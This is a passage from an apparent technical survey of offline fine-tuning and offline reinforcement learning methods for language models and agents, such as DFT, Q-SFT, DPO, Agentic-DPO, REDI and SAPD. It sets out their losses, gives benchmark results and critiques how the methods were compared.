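| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |

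They also tested DFT with rewards. They sampled four answers to each of 100,000 questions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and kept the roughly 140,000 correct solutions. Ordinary cloning of these solutions scored 24.0% and DFT scored 35.4%, while GRPO scored 32.0%. Beating GRPO with an offline method is impressive, but the test used only one small model and gave GRPO only four attempts per question.

Some of DFT's lead over ordinary fine-tuning may come from testing the models at a sampling temperature of 1, where a policy with sharper probabilities makes fewer random errors. The lead might have been somewhat smaller at a lower temperature.

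The derivation also applies to whole solutions, but the method works on individual tokens. When Wu and colleagues weighted each solution by its full probability, the smallest Qwen model scored 15.8%, no better than before training. These probabilities are so small that they shrink the loss to almost zero.

DFT does poorly when the student has to learn something new. On questions about facts from Wikipedia, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, but DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT hardly trains on answers to which the student assigns low probability, and it would likewise hardly train on the name of a tool the student has never used.

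### Later comparisons

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use the same lower bound to explain DFT's failures. In their analysis, the version of DFT for whole solutions corresponds to a choice of $q$ that gives more weight to traces to which the student already assigns high probability. Training makes those traces more likely, which raises their weight again, so the student concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. The paper's method, ASFT, adds a small KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

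Llama-2-7B's average score was 31.4% before training. After training on 10,000 medical questions, it was 33.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, 29.2% with DFT and 42.0% with ASFT. The penalty alone doesn't explain ASFT's gain, because adding it to ordinary fine-tuning gave only 31.0%. With 100,000 questions, DFT scored 38.1% and ordinary fine-tuning 35.7%, so DFT's weakness on new knowledge may depend on the amount of data.

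*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) limits drift differently, by borrowing the clipping from PPO. Its method, PSFT, treats every expert token as an action with an advantage of 1, and stops training on a token once its probability has risen more than 28% above its value in a recent copy of the model. After training on long mathematical solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 47.0% on mathematics with PSFT, slightly below the 48.0% from ordinary fine-tuning. On an instruction-following test, it scored 73.9% before training, 73.0% after PSFT and 54.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, PSFT also scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on both mathematics and other subjects.

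These methods look less reliable in a side-by-side test by another group. In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained them all on the same source of mathematics problems. The table shows averages over six benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 48.3% | 36.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 53.6% | 40.0% |
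| DFT | 49.7% | 56.8% | 40.8% |
| ASFT | 43.6% | 58.5% | 36.7% |
| PSFT | 43.9% | 53.7% | 40.4% |
| GRPO | 49.4% | 58.8% | 37.8% |

DFT still beats ordinary fine-tuning on all three models, but by 1 to 3 points instead of the 8 to 14 that Wu and colleagues found for similar models. Much of the difference seems to come from a stronger baseline. On the AMC 2023 competition, DFT brought the smallest Qwen model to 38.1% in the original study and 36.4% in the later one, while ordinary fine-tuning brought it to 18.8% and 31.3%. The untrained model also scored higher in the later study, so the test conditions probably differed. ASFT beats DFT on one model but falls well behind it on the other two.

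Gan and colleagues' own method, GFT, multiplies a token's loss by the student's probability for that token only when the probability is below a threshold, so more likely tokens keep their full weight. GFT had the highest score on all three models, at 54.9%, 61.8% and 41.3%. But it also compares the expert's solution with seven others, four of them written by the student, and lowers the probability of the worse ones, so its lead is not evidence that reweighting alone works.

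The student's current success rate can also set the weight. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), the student attempts each task twice, and the expert's trace gets a weight of one minus the share of successes. This is the advantage of a successful expert trace over the student's average. The method needs fresh attempts, so it isn't strictly offline, but it uses them only to set the weight. Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.4% on MATH-500 before any training, 52.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 57.4% after this method and 59.4% after GRPO. The weights therefore mostly prevented the drop that ordinary fine-tuning caused.

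### HarnessMDP and the limits of the data

All of these language-model results come from single written answers. *HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) applies advantage-weighted regression to agents but leaves the language model unchanged. It trains a separate controller to choose the agent's next operation from seven options: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit. The language model then carries out the chosen operation.

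Yi and Song collected several traces per task from the original harness and from exploratory versions of it. They weighted each trace by $e^{A/\beta}$, with the task's mean score as the baseline, as in the three-trace example. The table shows how two trained controllers changed the average score on held-out tasks, in percentage points.

| Setting | Score of the original harness | Plain imitation | Advantage-weighted |
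|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 33.7% | +8.2 | +18.2 |
| Database questions | 41.5% | +5.8 | +13.2 |
| Coding | 71.2% | −8.3 | +10.0 |
| Planning | 38.5% | 0.0 | +2.6 |
| Knowledge work | 45.0% | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| Research questions | 31.4% | −4.2 | −0.3 |
| Long-term memory | 45.3% | −5.8 | −0.3 |
| Several tools | 52.8% | −6.8 | −1.3 |

The weighted controller beat plain imitation in all eight settings. This fits the view that cloning copies a mixture, since the exploratory traces presumably included many poor decisions. Compared with the original harness, however, the weighted controller made a large difference in only three settings. Each setting had just 20 test tasks, and the same scoring procedure produced both the training rewards and the test scores. The coding gain depends on a revised scoring rule, which Yi and Song adopted because scores under the first rule were already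 close to the maximum.

They emphasise that the controller learned to check its work before submitting, but this can't fully explain the improvement. In customer service, it checked in only 17.2% of attempts, so even if every check had raised the score from zero to perfect, the average would have risen by 17.2 points, less than the 18.2 observed. Forcing a check before every submission also brought almost no gain there. On research questions, the controller submitted too early in 25% more of its attempts, which cancelled any benefit from checking.

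Yi and Song acknowledge that their method can strengthen useful patterns in the recorded traces but can't directly learn strategies that are missing from them. The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the expert's probability by a weight, so an action the expert never takes keeps a probability of zero. A network might still produce a new strategy by generalising from similar situations, but the loss doesn't reward it for doing so. The original harness almost never checked its work, so the examples of checking must have come mostly from the exploratory versions. Without those examples, the controller couldn't have learned to check its work, whatever temperature was chosen.

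## Offline reinforcement learning from failures, preferences and value estimates

With weights of zero or more, training can at most ignore a bad action. Other offline methods make more use of failures. Some directly lower the probability of a wrong action or trace, some train on comparisons between a better and a worse one, and some estimate how much reward each action leads to. Most also need a cloned policy, which may supply the starting parameters, serve as a reference that the student should stay near, or produce the mistakes that training then corrects.

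### Estimating what an action is worth

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ the next state. (Most methods also discount later rewards slightly.) A network can learn the values from a file of recorded steps by reducing the squared difference between the two sides. The agent then favours actions with high values.

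The maximum is a problem offline because it includes actions that nobody took in $s'$, so the network has to estimate their values without data. If three such actions each have a true value of 0.5 and the network's errors are −0.2, 0 and +0.3, the maximum is 0.8, and this overestimate raises the value estimates of earlier states. An online agent would discover the error by trying the action, which an offline agent cannot do.

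Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) adds a term to the loss that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) avoids evaluating those actions. It estimates how well the better recorded actions turn out, then trains the policy by cloning the recorded actions, weighted by their advantage. Neither method needs to start from a cloned policy.

### Joining two half-good traces

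Value learning can combine parts of different traces. Suppose a household robot must put a mug in the cupboard. It earns a reward of 1 for success and loses 0.1 for every step.

| Trace | What the robot does | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Goes to the table, takes the mug, puts it in the fridge and stops | −0.3 |
| B | Opens four empty drawers, goes to the table, takes the mug, puts it in the cupboard | 0.3 |

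Both traces include a state where the robot stands at the table holding the mug. From there, using the cupboard is worth 0.9 and using the fridge is worth −0.1. The Bellman equation uses the higher value, so going straight to the table at the start is worth $0.9-0.2=0.7$, while opening the drawers first is worth 0.3. An agent that follows these values combines the beginning of A with the end of B and earns 0.7, more than either trace. An outcome filter would keep only B, so the student would learn to open the drawers.

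The example assumes that holding the mug is the same state in both traces. But for a language model, the state is the visible history, as it is in *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024). When the robot takes the mug in trace B, its history still contains the four drawers. Two histories can start the same, but once they differ, they can never become identical again. The recorded traces for a task therefore form a tree. If the environment is deterministic, the best path through the tree is the best recorded trace, which a filter would also find.

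Any joining then depends on the network giving similar values to histories that differ in wording but leave the same work to do. Pretraining makes this plausible, but Hong and colleagues don't measure it separately. A harness that replaced the history with a short summary, as WebGPT's did, would make states coincide more often, but it might also merge states that require different actions.

### Reading token probabilities as values

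Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) applies these ideas to text. It adds output layers to a language model to estimate the value of each possible next token. During generation, these values raise or lower the token probabilities of a cloned policy, which serves as the reference.

In earlier tests on language tasks, value learning often did worse than supervised fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons. The layers added to estimate values start from random weights, which wastes the token probabilities learned in pretraining. The training target also keeps changing, because it depends on the network's own estimates.

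Their method, Q-SFT, stores the values in the token probabilities instead. It clones the data to get a policy $\pi_\phi$, then trains a second copy of the pretrained model, $p_\theta$, with the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\log p_\theta(a\mid s)+\frac{1-w}{|V|-1}\sum_{a'\ne a}\log p_\theta(a'\mid s)\Big],\qquad w=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\frac{p_{\bar\theta}(a'\mid s')}{\pi_\phi(a'\mid s')}.$$

Here $a$ is a single token, $V$ the vocabulary, $\gamma$ the discount and $\bar\theta$ a slowly updated copy of $\theta$. The weight $w$ estimates the token's value, on a scale where an attempt's return is at most 1. This is the ordinary cloning loss when $w=1$, but as $w$ falls, part of the target probability moves to the other tokens in the vocabulary.

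For example, if the cloned policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the token's value is 0.5, the learned probability settles near $0.4\times0.5=0.2$. Dividing by 0.4 recovers the value. Hong and colleagues prove that, except for actions of negligible value, the learned probability lies between the true value times the cloned probability and the true value itself. This makes it a conservative estimate, which can be too low to be useful for rare tokens. If a token has a value of 0.9 and a cloned probability of 0.01, its learned probability could be anywhere from 0.009 to 0.9.

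When the agent acts, it samples each token with probability proportional to $\pi_\phi(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta p_\theta(a\mid s)}$, where $\eta$ sets the influence of the values. It therefore needs two models at every step.

On WebShop, the simulated shop, GPT-2 medium scored an average of 0.55 after cloning and 0.63 after Q-SFT. On a visual version of ALFWorld, the household simulation, a larger model averaged about 14% success over six kinds of task after cloning, 10% after ILQL and 22% after Q-SFT. GPT-3.5, which generated the ALFWorld training traces, succeeded in 34% of them, so none of the three methods matched the success rate of the training data.

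Value learning did much better than cloning on a simulated robot, with no pretrained language model. The scripted policies that produced the data succeeded about 40% of the time. At picking up an object, cloning them succeeded 44% of the time, CQL 78% and Q-SFT 94%.

### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, learns from pairs of texts without estimating values. Each pair contains a better trace $y^+$ and a worse trace $y^-$ for the same task $x$.

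Its derivation reuses the formula behind advantage-weighted regression, with a reference policy in place of the expert's and the reward $r$ in place of the advantage:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

DPO assumes that a judge prefers $y^+$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The unknown $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference. Putting the student in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-likelihood of the recorded preferences gives

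$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big],\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The reference is usually the cloned policy, which also supplies the student's starting weights.

At the start, the student equals the reference, so the margin $m$ is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the better trace by 2 and lowers that of the worse one by 3. Then $m=5$, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls to 0.47. But the loss would be the same if the better trace's log-probability fell by 5 and the worse one's fell by 10. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between these changes, so training can make the better trace less likely too.

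The DPO gradient contains the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which starts at 0.5 and approaches zero as the margin $m$ grows. DPO therefore updates the student less and less on pairs that it already ranks correctly. With a larger $\beta$, this happens at a smaller margin.

### Comparing whole traces or single actions

Exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), a 2024 method, applies DPO to whole agent traces. A model fine-tuned on the expert's traces attempts the training tasks, and ETO pairs each failure with the expert's successful trace for the same task. DPO then trains the student on these pairs, using the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference. The cycle can repeat. ETO is offline only between rounds of exploration, because collecting failures requires running the environment.

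On whole traces, DPO treats even the good steps of a failed attempt as part of the worse text. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, compare single actions instead:

1. Clone the expert's traces and keep a frozen copy as the reference.
2. At a recorded state, sample four actions from the current student.
3. Discard actions that the program can't parse or that amount to the expert's action. Keep the most likely of the rest as the mistake.
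4. Train with DPO to prefer the expert's action to the mistake, and add the ordinary cloning loss with a weight of 0.5.
5. Sample new mistakes from the updated student and repeat, for up to five rounds.

The cloned model again provides the starting weights, the reference policy and the first mistakes. The method is offline because nobody executes the sampled actions, so every observation still comes from the dataset.

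The method's first update is similar to a cloning update. The gradient of each action's log-probability is again a one-hot vector minus the current probabilities, so subtracting the mistake's gradient from the expert action's gradient cancels the probabilities. If the mistakes were drawn at random from the reference, the average update would point from the student's distribution to the expert's, exactly as in cloning. The extra benefit must therefore come from choosing the most likely mistake and from later updates.

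The weak point is step 3, because an action that differs from the expert's isn't necessarily wrong. If the trace for the shiny-object question uses the depth image and the student proposes the overhead view, this method counts a good action as a mistake.

Chen and Yuille also had to keep the loss from rewarding format instead of decisions, so they augmented the data by writing the same tool call in several formats, renaming tools, and sometimes inserting an earlier mistake and its correction into the history. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, Qwen3.5-2B scored 90.9% with the full method and 72.5% when they dropped the cloning loss from the DPO stage. Without cloning before DPO, training lowered the model's score from 45.2% to 0%, because none of the output was in a valid format.

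### Why penalties can destroy a model

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, take a more direct approach called REDI. They clone a teacher's correct mathematics solutions, then continue training on pairs of correct and incorrect ones with the loss

$$-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|}+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{|y^-|},$$

where $|y|$ is a solution's length in tokens. REDI takes only its starting weights from the clone. The mistakes are the teacher's, and there is no reference policy. It is offline in the strictest sense, since the student generates nothing during training.

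With $\alpha=1$ and a high learning rate, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose to about 80.8% and then collapsed. The probabilities of the correct and incorrect solutions both fell sharply. DPO with $\beta=0.001$ peaked at about 80.9% and then collapsed in the same way. Larger values of $\beta$ kept training stable but lowered peak accuracy.

The gradient at a single wrong token helps explain this. The table compares how strongly different losses lower the score of a wrong token whose probability under the reference model is 0.5. The DPO columns omit the overall factor of $\beta$ and assume that the better text's probability stays fixed.

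| Wrong token's current probability $p$ | Penalty on $\log p$ | DPO, $\beta=1$ | DPO, $\beta=0.001$ | Penalty on $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

The penalty on $\log p$ is the reversed loss that gave Cheng and colleagues their worst scores. It has no lower limit and pushes hardest on tokens whose probability is already near zero. DPO with a very small $\beta$ behaves similarly until the margin becomes large. The probability taken from the wrong token also may not go to the right one. Each other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so most of the gain goes to tokens the student already gave high probability.

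These updates also affect correct solutions, many of which resemble the incorrect ones. Xu and colleagues say this side effect probably caused the collapse.

REDI sets $\alpha$ to 0.8, which prevented the collapse at the same high learning rate, probably because correct and incorrect solutions share many passages. With $\alpha=1$, the two terms roughly cancel on a shared passage, whereas $\alpha=0.8$ leaves about a fifth of the cloning gradient to maintain the passage's probability. The loss still has no minimum, so stability also depends on the falling learning rate and on making only one pass over the pairs.

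REDI's gain is smaller when the starting clone has been trained for longer. Starting from a clone that had made three passes over the correct solutions and averaged 41.9% over five benchmarks, tuned DPO reached 47.2% and REDI 48.3%. Two more passes of ordinary cloning alone brought the clone to 45.8%, and REDI raised this stronger clone to 49.5%. REDI also kept the clone's pass@16 about the same or improved it on all five benchmarks, which is encouraging for later reinforcement learning.

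Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, penalise the probability instead of its logarithm. Their loss is

$$-\sum_i R_i\,\bar p_i,\qquad \bar p_i=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)\Big),$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and $\bar p_i$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Since $\bar p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, no answer can contribute an unlimited penalty. The push against a wrong answer is proportional to $\bar p_i$, so it fades as the answer becomes less likely.

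But it fades very slowly on long answers. Halving $\bar p_i$ for a 30,000-token answer requires the log-probability of the whole answer to fall by about 20,800. The low learning rate and the limit of 800 training steps probably also helped keep training stable.

The clone answered 6,068 hard questions eight times each, and the researchers kept only questions with both correct and incorrect answers. Training then started from the clone's weights and used a fixed set of about 30,000 answers, which makes the method offline reinforcement learning. Because the student starts as the same model that wrote the answers, it at first stays close to the policy that produced the data.

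### Writing new answers in recorded states

A student model can also be trained on its own responses to recorded states. It receives the history up to some step in a trace and generates its own reasoning and action. The training program scores this response without executing the action. The next history also comes from the recorded trace, so the student's action doesn't affect its next input.

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) scores an action by how closely its text matches the expert's. The reward is $2M/T$, where $M$ is the length of the matching passages and $T$ is the combined length of the two actions. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. GRPO then compares several responses to the same state. The reward does not depend on the reasoning, so the student can reason in its own way.

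This reward provides a signal even if the student never completes a task, but textual similarity is a crude measure of whether an action is right. Suppose the expert reads a file with `cat notes.txt`. `less notes.txt`, which also displays the file, scores 0.74 when compared character by character, while `rm notes.txt`, which deletes it, scores 0.80.

The method starts from an ordinary instruction-following model rather than a clone, and needs only the file of traces during training. It discards states in which the student's responses all earn nearly the same reward, and the gain depends heavily on this filtering. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.6% to 27.6% with it, but only to 24.7% without it.

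Diao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPD*, use a teacher model's probabilities instead of the expert's exact action. The student writes eight responses to a recorded history. For each one, the teacher computes

$$q_i=\sum_{k}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_{i,k}\mid\cdot)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a_{i,k}\mid\cdot)},$$

where the sum covers the action's tokens but not the reasoning. The advantage is $q_i$ minus the group's average.

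Suppose the student gives two possible actions probabilities of 0.25 and 0.40, and the teacher gives them 0.50 and 0.10. Their scores are 0.69 and −1.39, so with one response of each kind the advantages are +1.04 and −1.04. If an unfamiliar history halved both of the teacher's probabilities, both scores would fall by 0.69 and the advantages would stay the same. But the comparison can't correct an error that affects only one action. SAPD also trains on the teacher's score for each token and uses simple rules to penalise repeated actions and invalid formats.

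SAPD doesn't run the environment during training, but it has to run both the student and the teacher. This is still much faster than letting the student complete whole tasks under the teacher's supervision. A training step took about a twelfth of the time on ALFWorld and about a fifth on search questions.

In one version, the teacher is a 3-billion-parameter model cloned from expert traces. A 1.5-billion-parameter student reached 96.6% on ALFWorld with this teacher, compared with 90.6% for plain cloning and 69.3% with a teacher trained by GRPO. Both teachers scored the student's responses in states from cloning data, and Diao and colleagues suggest that these states were less familiar to the GRPO teacher.

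In these methods, only the response being scored is on-policy. The history before it comes from another policy, and the student may rarely reach such states when it acts alone. For example, a student that gives each recorded action 80% of the teacher's probability is about 11% as likely as the teacher to produce a given sequence of ten recorded actions.

An earlier replay method, from *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), samples the step at position $t$ in proportion to $\kappa^t$, with $\kappa$ at most 1, to favour early steps. On a long task, this can leave too little training on the final steps. With $\kappa=0.9$ and 100 steps, the first ten steps get 65% of the samples. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) reports that this schedule does not work well on tasks with tens or hundreds of turns. That paper's method instead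 has the teacher complete attempts that the student began, which adds states the student is more likely to reach.

### When offline reinforcement learning beats cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare guarantees for the two approaches. They assume that the total reward of an attempt is at most 1, as it is for tasks that end in a pass or a fail. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the lost reward is at most

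$$\underbrace{\frac{(C-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N}}_{\text{cloning}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{C|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C|S|H}{N}}_{\text{conservative offline RL}}.$$

Here $H$ is the length of the task, $|S|$ the number of states and $N$ the number of recorded steps. The coefficient $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy's behavior, and equals 1 if the best policy produced the data.

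With $C=1$, cloning has the better bound, and no offline method can improve on it in general. But the first term in the cloning bound doesn't shrink with more data. If $C=1.01$ and $H=50$, that term is 0.25 for any $N$, while the offline reinforcement learning bound approaches zero as $N$ grows.

Kumar and colleagues identify several situations that favour offline reinforcement learning:

- The agent will start in different states from the expert.
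- Only a few states are *critical*, meaning that most actions there are bad. Elsewhere many actions work, and rewards help the student recognise them, whereas a clone still tries to copy the expert's exact mixture.
- The task is long, and the data are noisy but include the good actions.
- The agent can combine parts of different traces. This may take several rounds of value improvement, while advantage-weighted cloning performs only one.

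Their experiments with simulated robots support these conditions, but only after careful tuning. The table shows success rates for training on expert data.

| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized maze | 53.2% | 20.8% | 55.9% |
| The same maze, with more varied starts in the data | 55.2% | 19.0% | 67.0% |
| Opening a drawer and grasping an object | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% |

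On the 11 maze and manipulation tasks with expert data, conservative Q-learning (CQL) beat behavioral cloning on one task without tuning and on eight with tuning, which required no new attempts in the environment. Noisy data helped CQL far more than tuning did. On the drawer task, CQL reached 92.4% with noisy traces, while cloning reached 33.2% with the same amount of expert data.

Language agents meet some of these conditions. Most of their tasks have a single pass-or-fail reward, and the wording of a search usually matters less than which file the agent overwrites. But the bounds assume that states recur in the data, and text histories rarely repeat. The bounds are therefore a guide to when value learning might help, but not to how much. They also don't cover preference losses or penalties, so evidence about those has to come from experiments.

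The next table compares each method with cloning and, where available, online GRPO on the same model. The cloning results for *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* and *SAPD* are separate baselines, as neither method starts training from the cloned model. The τ-bench test simulates customer service for a shop.

| Method | Model and test | Cloning | Offline method | Online GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
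| Agentic-DPO | 9B, StableToolBench | 78.5% | 94.1% | 88.6% |
| Agentic-DPO | 9B, τ-bench | 21.7% | 41.4% | 40.0% |
| REDI | 1.5B, five mathematics and science tests | 45.8% | 49.5% | not reported |
| PCL-Reasoner | 32B, AIME 2024 | 85.7% | 90.9% | not reported |
| PCL-Reasoner | 32B, AIME 2025 | 84.2% | 85.6% | not reported |
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning | 7B, four mathematics tests | 16.6% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
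| SAPD, cloned teacher | 1.5B, ALFWorld | 90.6% | 96.6% | 72.8% |
| SAPD, cloned teacher | 1.5B, WebShop | 51.6% | 59.4% | 56.8% |

All the methods beat cloning, but some of the gains have other causes, such as data augmentation. On StableToolBench, cloning with Chen and Yuille's augmented data already reached 92.2%, and preferences added only 1.9 points. On τ-bench, the same augmentation reached only 23.8%, so the τ-bench results are the best evidence for learning from the student's own mistakes. But Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which only reweights the expert's tokens, reached 33.0% there. ETO, which compares whole traces, averaged 20.9% with a standard deviation of 11.8 points between runs, making it much less reliable than comparing single actions.

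PCL-Reasoner's average answer also became 36% longer on AIME 2024 and 53% longer on AIME 2025. The training questions needed very long answers, so some of the gain may come from learning to reason for longer. Lu and colleagues argue that their method is more stable and efficient than GRPO, but they did not train the same model with GRPO to check.

The mathematics baseline in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* was unusually weak, because cloning lowered the model's score from 24.6% to 16.6%. Starting GRPO from a clone of the expert's final solutions gave 17.4%, while starting it from the model that had practised in recorded states gave 28.3%. Deng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 5,000 expert traces of software repair, which raised the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs it fixed from 3.2% to 8.6%. A clone from another project fixed 4.2%, but it had learned from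 different traces, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

The comparisons with online training are also less impressive than they look. On ALFWorld, GRPO did 18 points worse than cloning, so SAPD's lead over GRPO mostly reflects GRPO's poor result. On StableToolBench, GRPO used only four attempts per group, and in many groups all four had the same outcome. On τ-bench, the difference between Agentic-DPO and GRPO is well within the variation between runs. But GRPO took 8.5 times as long per training step, so matching it is still a good result for an offline method.

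Agentic-DPO can learn only about mistakes in states the expert reached, and Chen and Yuille expect online training to do better on tasks that require exploring far beyond those states.

Replay may have a larger advantage when a model learns several tasks in turn. Diao and colleagues trained a student on WebShop, then ALFWorld, then search questions. It finished at 50.8% on WebShop and 90.5% on ALFWorld with SAPD, compared with 2.3% and 7.8% with cloning. The two methods did about equally well on the search questions. A developer who has all three sets of traces from the start could mix them instead of training in sequence, although Diao and colleagues warn that traces from very different tasks can interfere with each other.
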